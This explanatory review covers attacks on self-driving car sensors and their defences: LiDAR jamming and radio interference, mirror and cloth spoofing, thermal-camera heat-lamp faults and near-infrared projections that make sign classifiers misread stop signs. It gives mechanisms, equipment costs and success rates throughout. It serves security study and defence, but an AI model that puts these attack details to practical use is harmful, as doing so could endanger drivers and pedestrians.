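During a removal attack, the real echo usually still reaches the receiver, but it is weaker than the false pulses. A typical LiDAR unit records how the returning light varies over time, picks the strongest peak and discards the rest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes PULSAR-Net, a method that uses the full record.

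The defense works because many modern LiDAR units measure in several directions at once. The attacker's wide beam produces the same pattern in all the receivers, while a real echo depends on what each laser has hit. Subtracting the shared pattern left some attack pulses in place and deleted real echoes, so the researchers trained a neural network on simulated attacks to mark the false pulses. The software then finds the strongest remaining peak.

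In tests on a production-ready sensor, the method's reconstruction rate for vehicles hidden by real attacks was 92% when the sensor was stationary and 73% when it was moving. These are good results for a problem that many researchers had considered almost hopeless. However, the method needs data that most units discard, and it performs worse when the sensor is moving, which is the situation that matters most.

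Frequency-modulated LiDAR avoids timing separate flashes. It sends a continuous beam whose frequency rises steadily, then mixes the returning light with the light it is currently sending. The echo left earlier, so its frequency is lower, and the difference gives the distance:

frequency difference = sweep rate × delay

If the laser's frequency rises by 100 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from a van 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds, and its frequency differs by 40 megahertz from that of the light the sensor is then emitting. Ordinary light and simple laser flashes do not produce such a steady difference, so the sensor largely ignores them.

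This gives frequency-modulated LiDAR some protection, but an attacker who knows the sweep rate could try to imitate it. Rezaei and Hussein (2022) propose changing the rate at random for every frame, and claim that this makes the system "impossible to hack". That seems too strong, because a device that delayed and returned the sensor's own light would also return the correct sweep, though it would have to preserve the light's frequency very precisely. Sato and colleagues' nine sensors did not include this type, so their measurements are a poor guide to it. Nonaka and colleagues consider cost the main obstacle to wider use of frequency-modulated LiDAR in cars.

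### Interference that bypasses the optics

Radio waves can create a false signal in the electronics behind a LiDAR's receiver, so even a perfect check on incoming light can fail. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five commercial LiDAR models in *PhantomLiDAR* and produced four effects.

The mildest effect of the interference was an error of up to about 10 centimetres in the measured distances. In simulations, this reduced the average precision of five detectors by less than 8%. Stronger interference with the receiving circuit erased points, and a carefully shaped signal created false ones. The researchers used this method to draw a false pedestrian, and on the VLP-16 they injected more than 16,000 points in a ring around the sensor. They reported that laser attacks had injected at most 3,000 points at the same rotation speed. These counts are hard to compare with the 6,000 that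 Sato and colleagues reported, because a LiDAR unit collects more points per turn when it spins more slowly.

The fourth effect was to make the sensor shut itself down. LiDAR units monitor their temperature, voltage and motor, partly because a laser that stopped moving could injure someone's eyes. Interference with the monitoring circuits can imitate a serious fault. Two models responded by shutting down, and they stayed off after the interference stopped until somebody restarted them. Laser jamming, by contrast, works only while the attacker keeps doing it.

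Distance is the main limitation. Removal worked at up to 5.5 metres, but the shutdown required an aerial within 30 centimetres of one model and 50 centimetres of the other. The attacker does not need to aim precisely, though. At one metre, the aerial could point 35 degrees to the side and still hide a car.

Jin and colleagues also tested the removal attack on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The detector missed the attackers' car in 436 of 500 frames when that car drove nearby, and in 167 of 200 frames when the attackers waited at the roadside within 4 metres. These figures count frames rather than drives, and the team did not test a commercial self-driving car. Better shielding and filters could weaken the interference without reducing the sensor's range, but they would make the sensor more complex and expensive.

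### When the car loses its place

LiDAR also helps track a vehicle's position. Software compares each scan with earlier ones and calculates the movement that best aligns them. If a building appears 1 metre closer than before, the vehicle has probably moved 1 metre towards it. An attacker can disrupt this calculation without creating anything that looks like a car or a pedestrian.

*D-SLAMSpoof* misleads software that estimates a vehicle's movement by showing the sensor a false wall that moves towards and away from it. The wall moves only a little between scans, so the software matches its points with those from the previous scan and mistakes part of the wall's movement for the vehicle's own. Earlier attacks used a curved wall at a fixed distance. They worked mainly in open places, because elsewhere buildings and trees gave the software enough correct matches to outweigh the false ones.

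In simulations with 100 attacker positions on each of three routes, the older method caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 22.8% of trials, while the moving wall did so in 87.2%. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites an estimate that even a 0.29-metre error can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

In a real indoor test, the success rate was close to 100% for all three positioning programs. The researchers ran the programs 100 times on each recording, so the figure is little guide to how much the result would vary between drives. They also used the VLP-16, whose scan is unusually easy to predict. Newer sensors offer less protection against other methods, however. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), an attack using a moving mirror and no laser caused errors of up to 6.03 metres on a newer sensor.

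The proposed defence compares the LiDAR-based movement with the movement that inertial sensors measure. These sensors register acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, so false laser light does not affect them. The software combines two kinds of disagreement:

alarm score = a × direction error + b × speed error

The researchers choose the weights a and b in advance. If the score passes a threshold, the vehicle ignores its LiDAR position and estimates its movement from the inertial sensors alone. After the attack, it restarts the LiDAR positioning and joins the new path to the old one.

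In simulation, the detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, so about 4% of its alarms were false and it missed about 3% of the attacks. The defence needs no new hardware, but small errors in the inertial sensors add up, so a vehicle can rely on them only for a short time. The researchers also found it difficult to choose good weights for a route they did not know beforehand.

### Better detectors are not always safer

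Many earlier attack studies used detectors that are now several years old. To test more recent ones, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (*ATLAS*, 2026) added simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. They compared nine detectors, including some that combine several scans and one that also uses camera images.

Detectors that did better on ordinary data were generally better at finding real cars when an attack removed LiDAR points, but they were also more likely to report a false car. In the hardest test with a stationary false car, MSF-8f, which combines eight scans, reported it in 54% of cases, compared with 32% for the much weaker CenterPoint. When a removal attack covered a 60-degree sector and left about a tenth of the points in place, CenterPoint missed the real car in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for PTT, the strongest detector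 on ordinary data.

With a 20-degree sector, the simulated attack removed every point, so even a better detector could not help much, and each of the nine detectors failed in at least 94% of cases. Using earlier scans as well gave little protection, because the detectors relied mostly on the newest one. For a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans, a single attacked scan raised the miss rate from zero to about 47%, and four in a row raised it to about 90%. The rate fell to about 15% with the first clean scan, so an attacker has to keep the attack going.

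These rates are higher than an attacker could expect over a whole drive. For removal, Zhang and colleagues counted only the scans in which the simulated equipment fired successfully. They also counted a car as missed if the detector's box did not overlap it closely enough, though a vehicle might still brake for a car whose box is half a metre out of place.

The researchers think that a common training method makes detectors vulnerable to false cars. Developers often copy a car's points from one scan and paste them into another to create more training examples. The pasted car may be in a place where a real sensor could not have recorded it, such as behind a wall. A detector trained on such scans may learn to accept a car-shaped group of points anywhere, including one injected by an attacker.

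Zhang and colleagues gave one detector an early memory of which parts of the scene were occupied. It then missed fewer cars in removal tests, though often only slightly fewer, and reported more phantoms in five of six injection tests. This is indirect evidence for their explanation. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would be a more convincing test.

The basic trade-off seems better supported, because Sato and colleagues also found it using older detectors and a different method. The versions of PointPillars that were hardest to fool with a false car were generally the easiest to make miss a real one. Developers can partly choose between these errors by setting the minimum number of points that counts as a car. They usually prioritize detecting real cars, which makes an injection attack more likely to succeed.

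## How can ordinary objects and surfaces deceive LiDAR?

Mirrors, dark cloth and transparent films can deceive LiDAR without any laser or electronics. Mirrors and films redirect the sensor's own light, while dark cloth returns almost none of it. Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints make laser injection harder but give no protection against these objects, because the light in the echo came from the sensor.

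### A car that brakes for its own reflection

Suppose a pulse travels 6 metres to a roadside mirror, bounces to a parked van 9 metres from the mirror, and returns the same way. The unit computes

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object = 6 + 9 = 15 metres

and places a point 15 metres away in the direction in which it sent the pulse. The van therefore appears as a solid object behind the mirror, perhaps in the street that the car is about to turn into.

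A mirror can also hide whatever stands behind it. If an upright mirror reflects flat road, the false points lie at road level too, so the scan shows empty road behind the mirror.

*Seeing is Deceiving* tested both effects with an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR on the roof of a Kia Soul. In the hiding test, the car stood still 4 metres from a traffic cone. A mirror in front of the cone removed all of the cone's LiDAR points at each of the four angles tested, and the driving software, Autoware, marked the spot as free space. Autoware's map also omitted the mirror, which the car would have hit if it had driven on.

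*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a car approached a group of mirror panels at 8 km/h and detected its own reflection as a phantom object. With two panels, the CenterPoint detector reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74%. When Autoware controlled the car, the car stopped for the phantom, sometimes well before a turn and sometimes abruptly in the middle of it.

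The researchers say the car stopped in "every successful attack", which does not show how often the attack failed. A following car crashed into the braking car only in simulation.

### Removing the reflection

*Seeing is Deceiving* tried its thermal-camera check on both attacks. In sample images, the phantom showed no heat of its own, and the mirror in the hiding test stood out as a cool rectangle against the warmer road. Hot weather, rain or a dirty lens can weaken this check. A real car that has been parked for hours may be barely warmer than the road, so a missing heat signature does not prove that an object is fake.

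MirrorGuard needs only the LiDAR data. It looks for large, flat, bright surfaces that could be mirrors, then for points that appear to lie behind them. An opaque mirror would have blocked a direct pulse to any such point, so the light must have taken another route. The software also checks whether the points are unusually dark, because the light loses energy at the mirror twice:

brightness of phantom ≈ brightness of real object × reflectance²

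If a mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% is left after both reflections. In practice the loss was much greater. Bouferroum and colleagues found that real phantoms were about a seventh as bright as their background.

In nine recordings of the earlier mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom car's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantoms. It left 99.99% of all other points untouched. In simulated drives with Autoware, the car no longer stopped for the phantom and was no longer hit by the car behind it.

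These results are strong for an attack that creates a phantom with a flat, stationary mirror, but the method does not cover hidden objects or curved or moving mirrors. It also holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror for up to about 0.7 seconds while it confirms a phantom. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time, so a false suspicion could delay the detection of a real pedestrian. Clear glass is also difficult because some light passes through it, so a point behind a shop window may be a real person.

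### Cloth that hides landmarks

Some dark materials absorb so much infrared light that the LiDAR unit detects no echo. An attacker could cover an obstacle with such a material, but *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to disrupt positioning. Software that tracks a vehicle by comparing scans depends heavily on a few distinctive places, such as the corner of a wall. If cloth of this kind hides the most useful ones, the software has to rely on poorer matches.

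Lao and colleagues first deleted such places from recorded scans in KITTI, a public collection of drives in Germany. They tested three neural networks that align pairs of scans, and counted an alignment as correct if it was within 0.3 metres and half a degree. The share of correct alignments fell from 94% to 79% for GeoTransformer, from 73% to 57% for D3Feat and from 66% to 53% for HRegNet. Deleting places at random reduced the share less.

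Autoware uses an older alignment method without a neural network. When the researchers deleted six regions at a crossroads from its scans, its position error reached 0.5 metres. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites an estimate that a smaller error is enough to take a car out of its lane. Satellite positioning gradually corrected the error after the car left the area.

For a road test, the team hung cloth in front of roadside objects and drove past with a VLP-16 LiDAR, without using satellite positioning to correct the result. Hiding a single region raised GeoTransformer's error from 0.13 to 5.95 metres for one pair of scans. The researchers had picked a vulnerable place, and GeoTransformer had been the most robust of the three networks in simulation, so this one pair is weak evidence of how often the attack would work.

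Lao and colleagues conclude that the attack works on LiDAR units with 16, 64 and 128 beams. That seems premature, because they scanned real cloth only with the 16-beam VLP-16. For the other two, they deleted points in software.

Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues tested absorbing cloth on several sensors in *Invisible but Detected*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The cloth removed 99.5% of the points on the VLP-16, but less than 10% at most distances on three others. It lay flat on the road, while Lao and colleagues' cloth hung upright, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the VLP-16 may be unusually easy to deceive with cloth, as it is with lasers.

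As a defence, Lao and colleagues retrained the networks on up to 1,000 attacked samples. This brought the share of correct alignments close to normal for all three, although they tested the retrained networks only against simulated attacks. They also suggest looking for places where a camera shows a dark sheet and the LiDAR shows a hole, but they did not test this.

### An empty patch that a detector reads as a car

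A missing patch of points can also make a detector report an object that isn't there. Kobayashi and colleagues used simulations to find the shape of mirror sheet that most often misled the PointPillars detector, then laid the sheet flat on an empty road. It reflected the pulses away and left a gap like the shadow behind a real car, and the detector reported a car.

A detector can learn from its training data to treat a car-shaped gap in the LiDAR points as a car. The people who labelled the KITTI dataset also marked cars that the LiDAR could barely detect. Of the 28,242 labelled cars, 2,820 contain ten LiDAR points or fewer, and 332 of those contain none.

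In the physical test, a stationary Ouster OS1-64 recorded 50 scans at each of five distances from the sheet. The table shows the share of scans in which each detector reported a false car.

| Distance to the sheet | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The attack on PointPillars worked only at distances of roughly 5 to 20 metres. A car driving at 50 km/h would cover those 15 metres in about a second, which may still be long enough to trigger hard braking.

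The attack also depends heavily on the detector's design and how developers trained it. It failed completely in simulation against PointRCNN, which detects objects from individual points and ignores gaps. It also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on two other datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, which label only objects that contain LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way and retrained the detector, the attack lost most of its effect. This is good evidence that the labels cause the weakness, because the detector's design stayed the same.

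However, changing the training data may only replace one weakness with another. In Sato and colleagues' simulations of laser attacks, the version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes was the one that detected a false car every time.

BBValidator, a defence by Kobayashi and colleagues, counts the LiDAR points inside each box the detector reports and rejects boxes with too few. It raises the bottom of each box slightly to exclude points on the road. With suitable settings, it stopped all 111 successful attacks in the test and hardly changed the detector's average precision on KITTI. A high threshold sometimes made the detector miss real vehicles, though a camera still detected them. The check would not stop a mirror phantom, because the phantom can contain plenty of points.

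### Objects with misleading shapes

An attacker can also design an object that the LiDAR measures correctly but the detector misinterprets. Researchers from Baidu and two US universities showed this with a method called LiDAR-Adv, according to RNT Foundation's *Fooling LiDAR, the auto-drive failsafe*. They began with a black-box search modelled on evolution, which repeatedly changes a shape and keeps the versions that mislead the detector most. LiDAR-Adv itself is a white-box method that needs far less trial and error because it uses the detector's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each part of the surface would change the output.

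An object hidden from a detector still blocks laser pulses, leaving a shadow in the point cloud. Hau (2022) proposes using these shadows to find hidden objects. However, a mirror sheet on the road also creates a shadow, even though there is no obstacle. Software that treated every unexplained shadow as an obstacle would brake for the sheet, so it would also need to look for points from a solid surface in front of the shadow.

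### Tape over the sensor window

The attacks described so far change the car's surroundings, but an attacker who can touch the car can alter the sensor's view directly. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" at the vehicle security conference VehicleSec in August 2026. The attacker puts a specific tape over the LiDAR unit or camera (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*).

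Laskov's summary gives no measurements, but geometry indicates how much a film that bends light could matter. The LiDAR unit would still assume that each pulse left in the original direction, so it would put the point in the wrong place:

sideways error = distance × tan(bending angle)

If the film bent the light by 2 degrees, an object 30 metres away would appear about 1 metre to the side, which could make a parked car seem to be in the wrong lane. The measured distance would hardly change, so checking it would not reveal the problem. A second LiDAR unit with an overlapping view should measure a different position for the object, unless the attacker had covered that unit too.

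*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies a similar attack on cameras that uses a small scratch on the front of the lens. The scratch affects one vehicle wherever it goes, unlike a changed road sign, which affects every vehicle that passes it. The defender therefore has to inspect the sensor's optics, since looking for suspicious objects in the scene is little help. The same applies to tape on a LiDAR window.

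### Are these attacks more practical than lasers?

Mirrors and other materials are much cheaper and easier to use than a laser that has to track a moving car. The mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving* cost about $60. But some of these attacks still take preparation. Lao and colleagues had to work out which landmarks each positioning program relied on, and a landmark that matters to one program may not matter to another.

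| Attack | What the attacker needs | What passers-by may notice | How long it works | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Specialised equipment, precise aim and sometimes precise timing | Equipment, but no visible beam | Only while the attacker keeps firing | Often unusual points in the recorded data |
| Mirror or mirror sheet | Cheap materials and a suitable location | A mirror, or something like a puddle | Until it moves, gets dirty or breaks | The mirror or sheet |
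| Absorbing cloth | Suitable cloth and knowledge of the positioning software | A dark sheet beside the road | While it covers the right places | The cloth |
| Tape on the sensor | Brief access to the car | Tape, if someone inspects the sensor | Until someone removes it | The tape |

An attacker can put a mirror or sheet in place and leave, and the object may affect every similar vehicle that passes. However, the attacker then has less control than a laser operator, who can wait for a particular car and stop afterwards. A mirror works only from certain positions, and someone may remove it before the intended car arrives. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rain, wind and the weight of passing vehicles could all spoil their mirror sheet.

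The materials also leave physical evidence. Investigators may find a mirror at the roadside and perhaps learn who bought or placed it, whereas a laser operator can take the equipment away. But if someone removes the mirror first, the recorded scan may contain little sign of an attack, because every false point comes from a real reflection of the sensor's own laser pulse.

### Telling an attack from an accident

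Glass buildings, polished cars and wet roads also reflect laser pulses away from the sensor or towards other objects. Roboticists have for years usually treated such errors as ordinary measurement noise. A puddle can leave a gap in the LiDAR data for the road, much as a mirror sheet does, and dirt on a sensor window can weaken or block the signal, as tape might.

A fleet operator can narrow down the cause by comparing vehicles. If many cars detect the same phantom object at one corner, something at that corner is probably responsible. If one car makes similar errors everywhere, its sensor is the more likely cause. Neither pattern shows that someone caused the errors deliberately, since a new glass façade would affect many cars and a badly fitted sensor would affect only one.

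Disagreement between sensors does not prove that the LiDAR is wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* notes that in the dark a camera may miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects correctly, so a car that dismissed every object its camera missed could hit one. The researchers suggest slowing down until later measurements resolve the conflict. This is sensible whether the cause is a mirror or a shop window, but it still lets an attacker disrupt traffic.

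## How can heat and invisible light mislead a vehicle's cameras?

Attackers can mislead a vehicle's cameras by adding heat to the scene for a thermal camera, or near-infrared light for an ordinary one. They can't fake an echo, because cameras send out no signal of their own. Heat can disrupt a thermal camera's automatic image adjustment before any AI model receives the image. Near-infrared light can put marks on a traffic sign that the camera records but the driver can't see.

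Most of the evidence on thermal cameras in vehicles comes from Bhupathiraju and colleagues. They pointed three cameras, the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130, at a ceramic heat lamp like those used in reptile tanks. They found separate faults in the contrast adjustment, the calibration and the lens.

### One hot lamp can darken everything else

Many thermal cameras use a method called plateau equalisation to fit their readings into 256 levels of grey. The camera counts the pixels at each intensity, caps each count at a fixed limit, and redistributes the excess. This stops a large area of similar temperature, such as the road, from taking up most of the grey levels.

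If no peak reaches the limit, the camera cuts nothing off and, according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, stretches the image evenly between its coldest and hottest points. This happens without an attacker when a scene contains many different temperatures. With the limit set to one typical value, no peak reached it in 19% of the images in FLIR's collection of driving scenes and 61% of those in another thermal dataset.

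For the T2S, the researchers found that this formula fitted their measurements best:

output = 0.83 × (I − Imin) / (Imax − Imin) × 255

Here I is the intensity of the pixel, and Imin and Imax are the lowest and highest intensities in the whole image. Temperature can serve as a rough stand-in for intensity. In a street scene that ranges from 10 to 35 °C, a pedestrian whose surface is at 33 °C appears at

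0.83 × (33 − 10) / (35 − 10) × 255 ≈ 195

which is a light grey. If a lamp at 240 °C enters the view, Imax rises from 35 to 240, and the same pedestrian appears at

0.83 × (33 − 10) / (240 − 10) × 255 ≈ 21

which is almost black. The pedestrian is as warm as before, but their brightness has fallen by 89%. The road darkens too. At 20 °C, it falls from about 85 to 9, so the difference between pedestrian and road shrinks from 110 grey levels to 12. A detector that relies on warm shapes standing out now has very little to work with.

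In the laboratory, the researchers measured a drop of 91% with the lamp close to the camera. The example agrees with this result partly by luck, because its temperatures are invented and heat radiation rises faster than temperature. With the lamp 20 metres away, the drop was still 50%. In the example, a highest reading of 60 °C would halve the pedestrian's brightness.

The pedestrian's position made no difference because the camera applies the same stretch to the whole image. A lamp on one side of the road can therefore hide someone on the other side.

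To measure the effect on AI models, Bhupathiraju and colleagues digitally added the lamp to FLIR's driving images and ran three detectors on them. With the lamp at 150 °C, the average precision for pedestrians fell below 0.1 for all three. Without the lamp, it was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.35 for YOLOv5 and 0.30 for YOLOv8, so the two YOLO detectors were weak even without an attack. Under attack, cars were somewhat easier to detect than pedestrians.

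Switching to another contrast method may not solve the problem. CLAHE adjusts each part of the image separately, which limits the damage to the area around the heat source, but the detectors still missed 66% to 81% of the targeted pedestrians. With a third method, BBHE, they missed 72% to 87%. Two models that combine thermal and visible-light images also lost accuracy.

### A false shape that outlasts the heat

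A thermal camera corrects for drift in its pixels by keeping a running estimate of each pixel's error and periodically updating the amount it subtracts. This works well if the scene keeps changing, because passing cars and people average out.

Because a lamp that stays in the same part of the image does not average out, the camera treats some of its heat as an error in those pixels and subtracts too much. The mistake is hard to notice while the lamp is there, but the camera keeps subtracting after the lamp is gone, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the lamp. If the attacker gives the heat source a human outline, the patch looks like a person.

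The patch develops gradually because the camera uses a moving average, which mixes each new value with the previous result:

new result = w × new value + (1 − w) × previous result

The weight w was about 0.2 for the T2S. Suppose that a pixel should have a brightness of 100, but the faulty correction reduces it to 60. After one step, the result is

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92

After five steps it is about 73, and after ten it is about 64. The change is 99.9% complete after 31 steps, which took about 31 seconds on the T2S, 41 seconds on the XK-C130 and almost three minutes on the Boson. The false shape then stays until the next calibration, so it can mislead a car long after the car has passed the lamp.

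A difference of 40 grey levels, as in this example, was enough for each of the three detectors to report a pedestrian in at least 80% of the digitally altered images.

The attacker has to heat the right pixels at about the right time. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest doing this while a car waits at a traffic light, and estimate that it would work about 83% of the time during a two-minute stop. But that estimate assumes the camera recalibrates every minute, and they say elsewhere that two to five minutes is usual. If the camera recalibrates every two minutes, their formula gives about 21%. The formula also gives probabilities above 100% for long enough exposures, so it is a rough guide at best.

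Distance is another obstacle. In the outdoor tests of this fault, the lamp was 50 centimetres from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the Boson. Most drivers would notice a lamp half a metre from their car's camera, but a robotaxi has no driver. The researchers note that a larger hot surface, such as part of an engine, could have a similar effect from further away.

### Ghosts in the lens

Some of the radiation from a very hot object reflects between the surfaces of the lens and forms a second, fainter image. This ghost appears on the opposite side of the image's optical centre:

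ghost position = 2 × centre − source position

If the image centre is at horizontal pixel 320 and the lamp is at pixel 120, the ghost appears at pixel 520. The same rule applies to its vertical position. Since thermal lenses preserve the shape of the source, a lamp with a human outline can produce a human-shaped ghost in the middle of an empty lane.

With the Boson camera stationary 2 metres from the lamp, all three detectors classified the ghost as a pedestrian every time. When the camera moved towards the lamp at 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. The ghost moves whenever the lamp's position in the image changes, so it is hard to keep in a convincing place. This fault currently looks like the least dangerous of the three to a moving car.

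The ghost attack also partly conflicts with the contrast attack. A lamp that darkens the whole image also darkens its own ghost, so the researchers had to set the Boson camera to avoid this darkening before they could measure ghosts properly.

### Results at 40 km/h

Bhupathiraju and colleagues mounted the cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h to test the contrast and calibration faults. In the contrast test, a pedestrian stood next to the lamp while the car approached from 50 metres away. In the calibration test, the team drove 500 metres after exposing the cameras to the lamp. The ranges in the table cover the three detectors.

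| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

The XK-C130 resisted the contrast attack best, perhaps because its maker uses a different equalisation method. However, it was still easy to deceive through calibration.

Daylight gave little protection. In a separate test with stationary cameras, the miss rate for the T2S and Boson images was 100% both by day and at night. False shapes took longer to create by day, when road surfaces are warmer.

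The 100% figures come with caveats. In the night tests, the researchers set the Boson to produce the even stretch, imitating a scene with many temperatures. On a road where the camera's normal equalisation keeps working, the lamp should do less harm. The researchers confirmed that the detectors worked without a lamp at 5 to 12 metres, but the driving test began much further away, where a detector may miss some pedestrians anyway. The tests measured the detectors' output, so they do not show whether a complete driving system would have braked.

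Driving software that tracks objects over time might be able to detect a false shape from the calibration fault. The shape keeps the same position and size in the image, while a real pedestrian ahead appears larger as the car approaches.

### Repairing the camera's processing

The researchers developed a defence for each fault. All three work inside the camera's processing, before the image reaches the AI model.

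The first defence ignores the spike that a very hot object causes in the count of pixels at each intensity. In the street example, the camera would leave out the lamp when setting Imax, and the pedestrian's brightness would return to about 195. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the defence reduced the loss of average precision from 50% to 4%. In real images with the lamp beside a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN detected the person in 96% of cases at 20 metres and in all cases at 10 metres or less. The method also barely changed 565 ordinary images that contained harmless heat sources such as sunlight.

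The second defence counts how long each pixel's correction has been rising without a break. If it rises for more than a few seconds, the camera pauses that correction until the trend reverses. Genuine drift is less steady, so the camera can still correct it. The researchers worried that this might interfere with the image of a person standing still, but small body movements kept interrupting the trend. During a five-minute test, the camera paused its correction for only 3.6 seconds, and the detector still recognised the person with 92% confidence.

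The third defence looks for areas hot enough to cause a ghost and darkens the opposite part of the image. It removed every ghost in the test. A person's skin and clothes are too cool to trigger it. However, it might also darken a real pedestrian standing where a ghost would appear, and the published tests do not show how often that would matter.

These results are promising because the fixes address the causes and would not require a carmaker to retrain its detector. But the tests used the same simple attacks that the defences were designed to stop. An attacker who knew the rules would try to stay within them, and only a test against such an attacker would show how much protection remains.

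Carmakers also cannot easily add the fixes themselves, because the camera manufacturers control the software. "Everything that we discovered is internal to the sensor," Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026). Her team informed the manufacturers but did not expect to hear back.

The faults are worth fixing even if nobody ever attacks a car this way, because sunlight, exhaust pipes and other hot objects can trigger them by accident.

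### Why ordinary cameras record light that drivers cannot see

The silicon chip in an ordinary camera responds to near-infrared light, and the red, green or blue filter in front of each pixel usually lets some of it through. The camera's software has no separate channel for this light, so it treats it as part of the visible colours. An infrared lamp that is invisible to people may therefore appear red, purple or magenta in the image, depending on the chip.

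In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues report that many vehicle cameras lack the usual infrared-blocking filter. They give the Tesla Model 3 as an example and say that systems from Mobileye and Mercedes also use infrared-sensitive cameras. Manufacturers leave the filter out because the extra light helps cameras detect lane markings and other details in the dark.

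The missing filter matters most in cars that rely on the driver as a backup. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) points out that a driver can notice a sticker on a stop sign and take over, but cannot notice an attack that leaves the sign looking normal.

### From false red lights to altered speed limits

Early results were mixed. Modas and colleagues report tests in which infrared LEDs had no effect on a vehicle's camera. An infrared-blocking filter on the camera would explain this, though the light may also have been too weak.

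In 2021, Wang, Yao and colleagues showed in *I Can See the Light* that infrared light could make a camera detect a false signal, as well as dazzle it. They used infrared LEDs in a traffic light to create a red signal that people could not see, according to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic-light detectors. A car that responded to it would stop at a green light. In *The Invisible Danger*, the car security company VicOne lists Tesla's cars among those affected.

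*Invisible Reflections* then used an infrared laser to put invisible spots on traffic signs. According to Zimmer and colleagues, the equipment costs thousands of dollars, and the spots can make a model misread a sign but give the attacker little control over which sign it reports instead. That control matters because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a higher speed limit may behave much more dangerously than one that reports an unknown sign.

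Zimmer and colleagues gained this control by projecting a pattern of infrared light onto the sign with equipment that cost less than $50. Software first searched for a pattern that would push the model towards a chosen answer, using only the scores the model gave to each possible sign and no knowledge of its inner workings. The search also simulated changes in distance, angle, brightness and alignment, so that the pattern would keep working as a car approached.

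The researchers tried ten patterns for each aim. The stationary results below show how many of the ten worked outdoors, and the driving results show the share of video frames in which the model gave the intended wrong answer.

| Aim of the attack | Stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit look lower | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit look higher | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
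| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Make any sign look like a different one | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

In one video, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of 163 frames, so checking for sudden changes between frames would probably not help much.

Zimmer and colleagues attacked research models, not the software of a commercial car. An attacker who cannot query a car's model would have to compute the pattern with another model, and it might not work on the car. In simulations with four models, patterns made for one model caused errors in another in about 56% to 77% of cases. Those attacks could succeed with any wrong answer, which is easier than causing a particular one.

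### Invisible lights that the attacker can switch on

In the newest study of this kind, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put the light source in front of the sign instead of projecting onto it. They attached infrared LEDs to a small arm that spins so fast that people see through it, as they would a spinning fan. A camera with a long enough exposure merges the lights into a bright disc or part of one. An attacker can leave the device in place and switch the LEDs on for a particular car.

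Kühr and colleagues tested 12 models at distances of 5 to 20 metres. From 10 metres onwards, the light misled most of them in most frames, but the models differed greatly. A ResNet-50 trained on German signs misread the stop sign in almost every frame at every distance. Only one of the two light patterns misled the detector Faster R-CNN, and only at 20 metres.

Many models recognised the stop sign correctly again at 5 metres, but that would be too late for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car would cover 5 metres in about a third of a second and need nearly three times that distance just to brake.

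When the LEDs were off and the arm kept spinning, the models almost always read the signs correctly. This is good evidence that the light caused the errors, since the device covered the same part of the sign whether the LEDs were on or off. The light's position also mattered. When the researchers deliberately placed it poorly, one model's error rate at 10 metres fell from 100% to about 5%.

The team then drove past a speed-limit sign five times in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h. The seven models got between 23% and 98% of the frames in a run wrong. This was a useful check that the attack still works when the vehicle is moving, but the vehicle was moving far more slowly than it would on a road.

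### Bright daylight weakens the attack

Unlike the heat attacks, near-infrared attacks must be bright enough to stand out against other light. Zimmer and colleagues simulated a lamp of fixed strength at different levels of surrounding light, measured in lux. Attacks meant to make German speed limits look lower succeeded 96% of the time at 10 lux, which is darker than a well-lit street, and 92% of the time at 2,000 lux. The success rate fell to 41% at 4,000 lux and below 5% at 5,000. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux.

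The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, the light level of a very overcast day. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to results on a sunny road, where the attacker would need a far stronger lamp.

Kühr and colleagues face a further limit. The camera's exposure has to last for at least one full turn of the light pattern:

exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

In daylight, cameras use very short exposures, so they capture only a fragment of the disc. The researchers therefore present their method as an attack for dawn, dusk and night. At close range, many success rates were higher in their night tests with car headlights than during the day.

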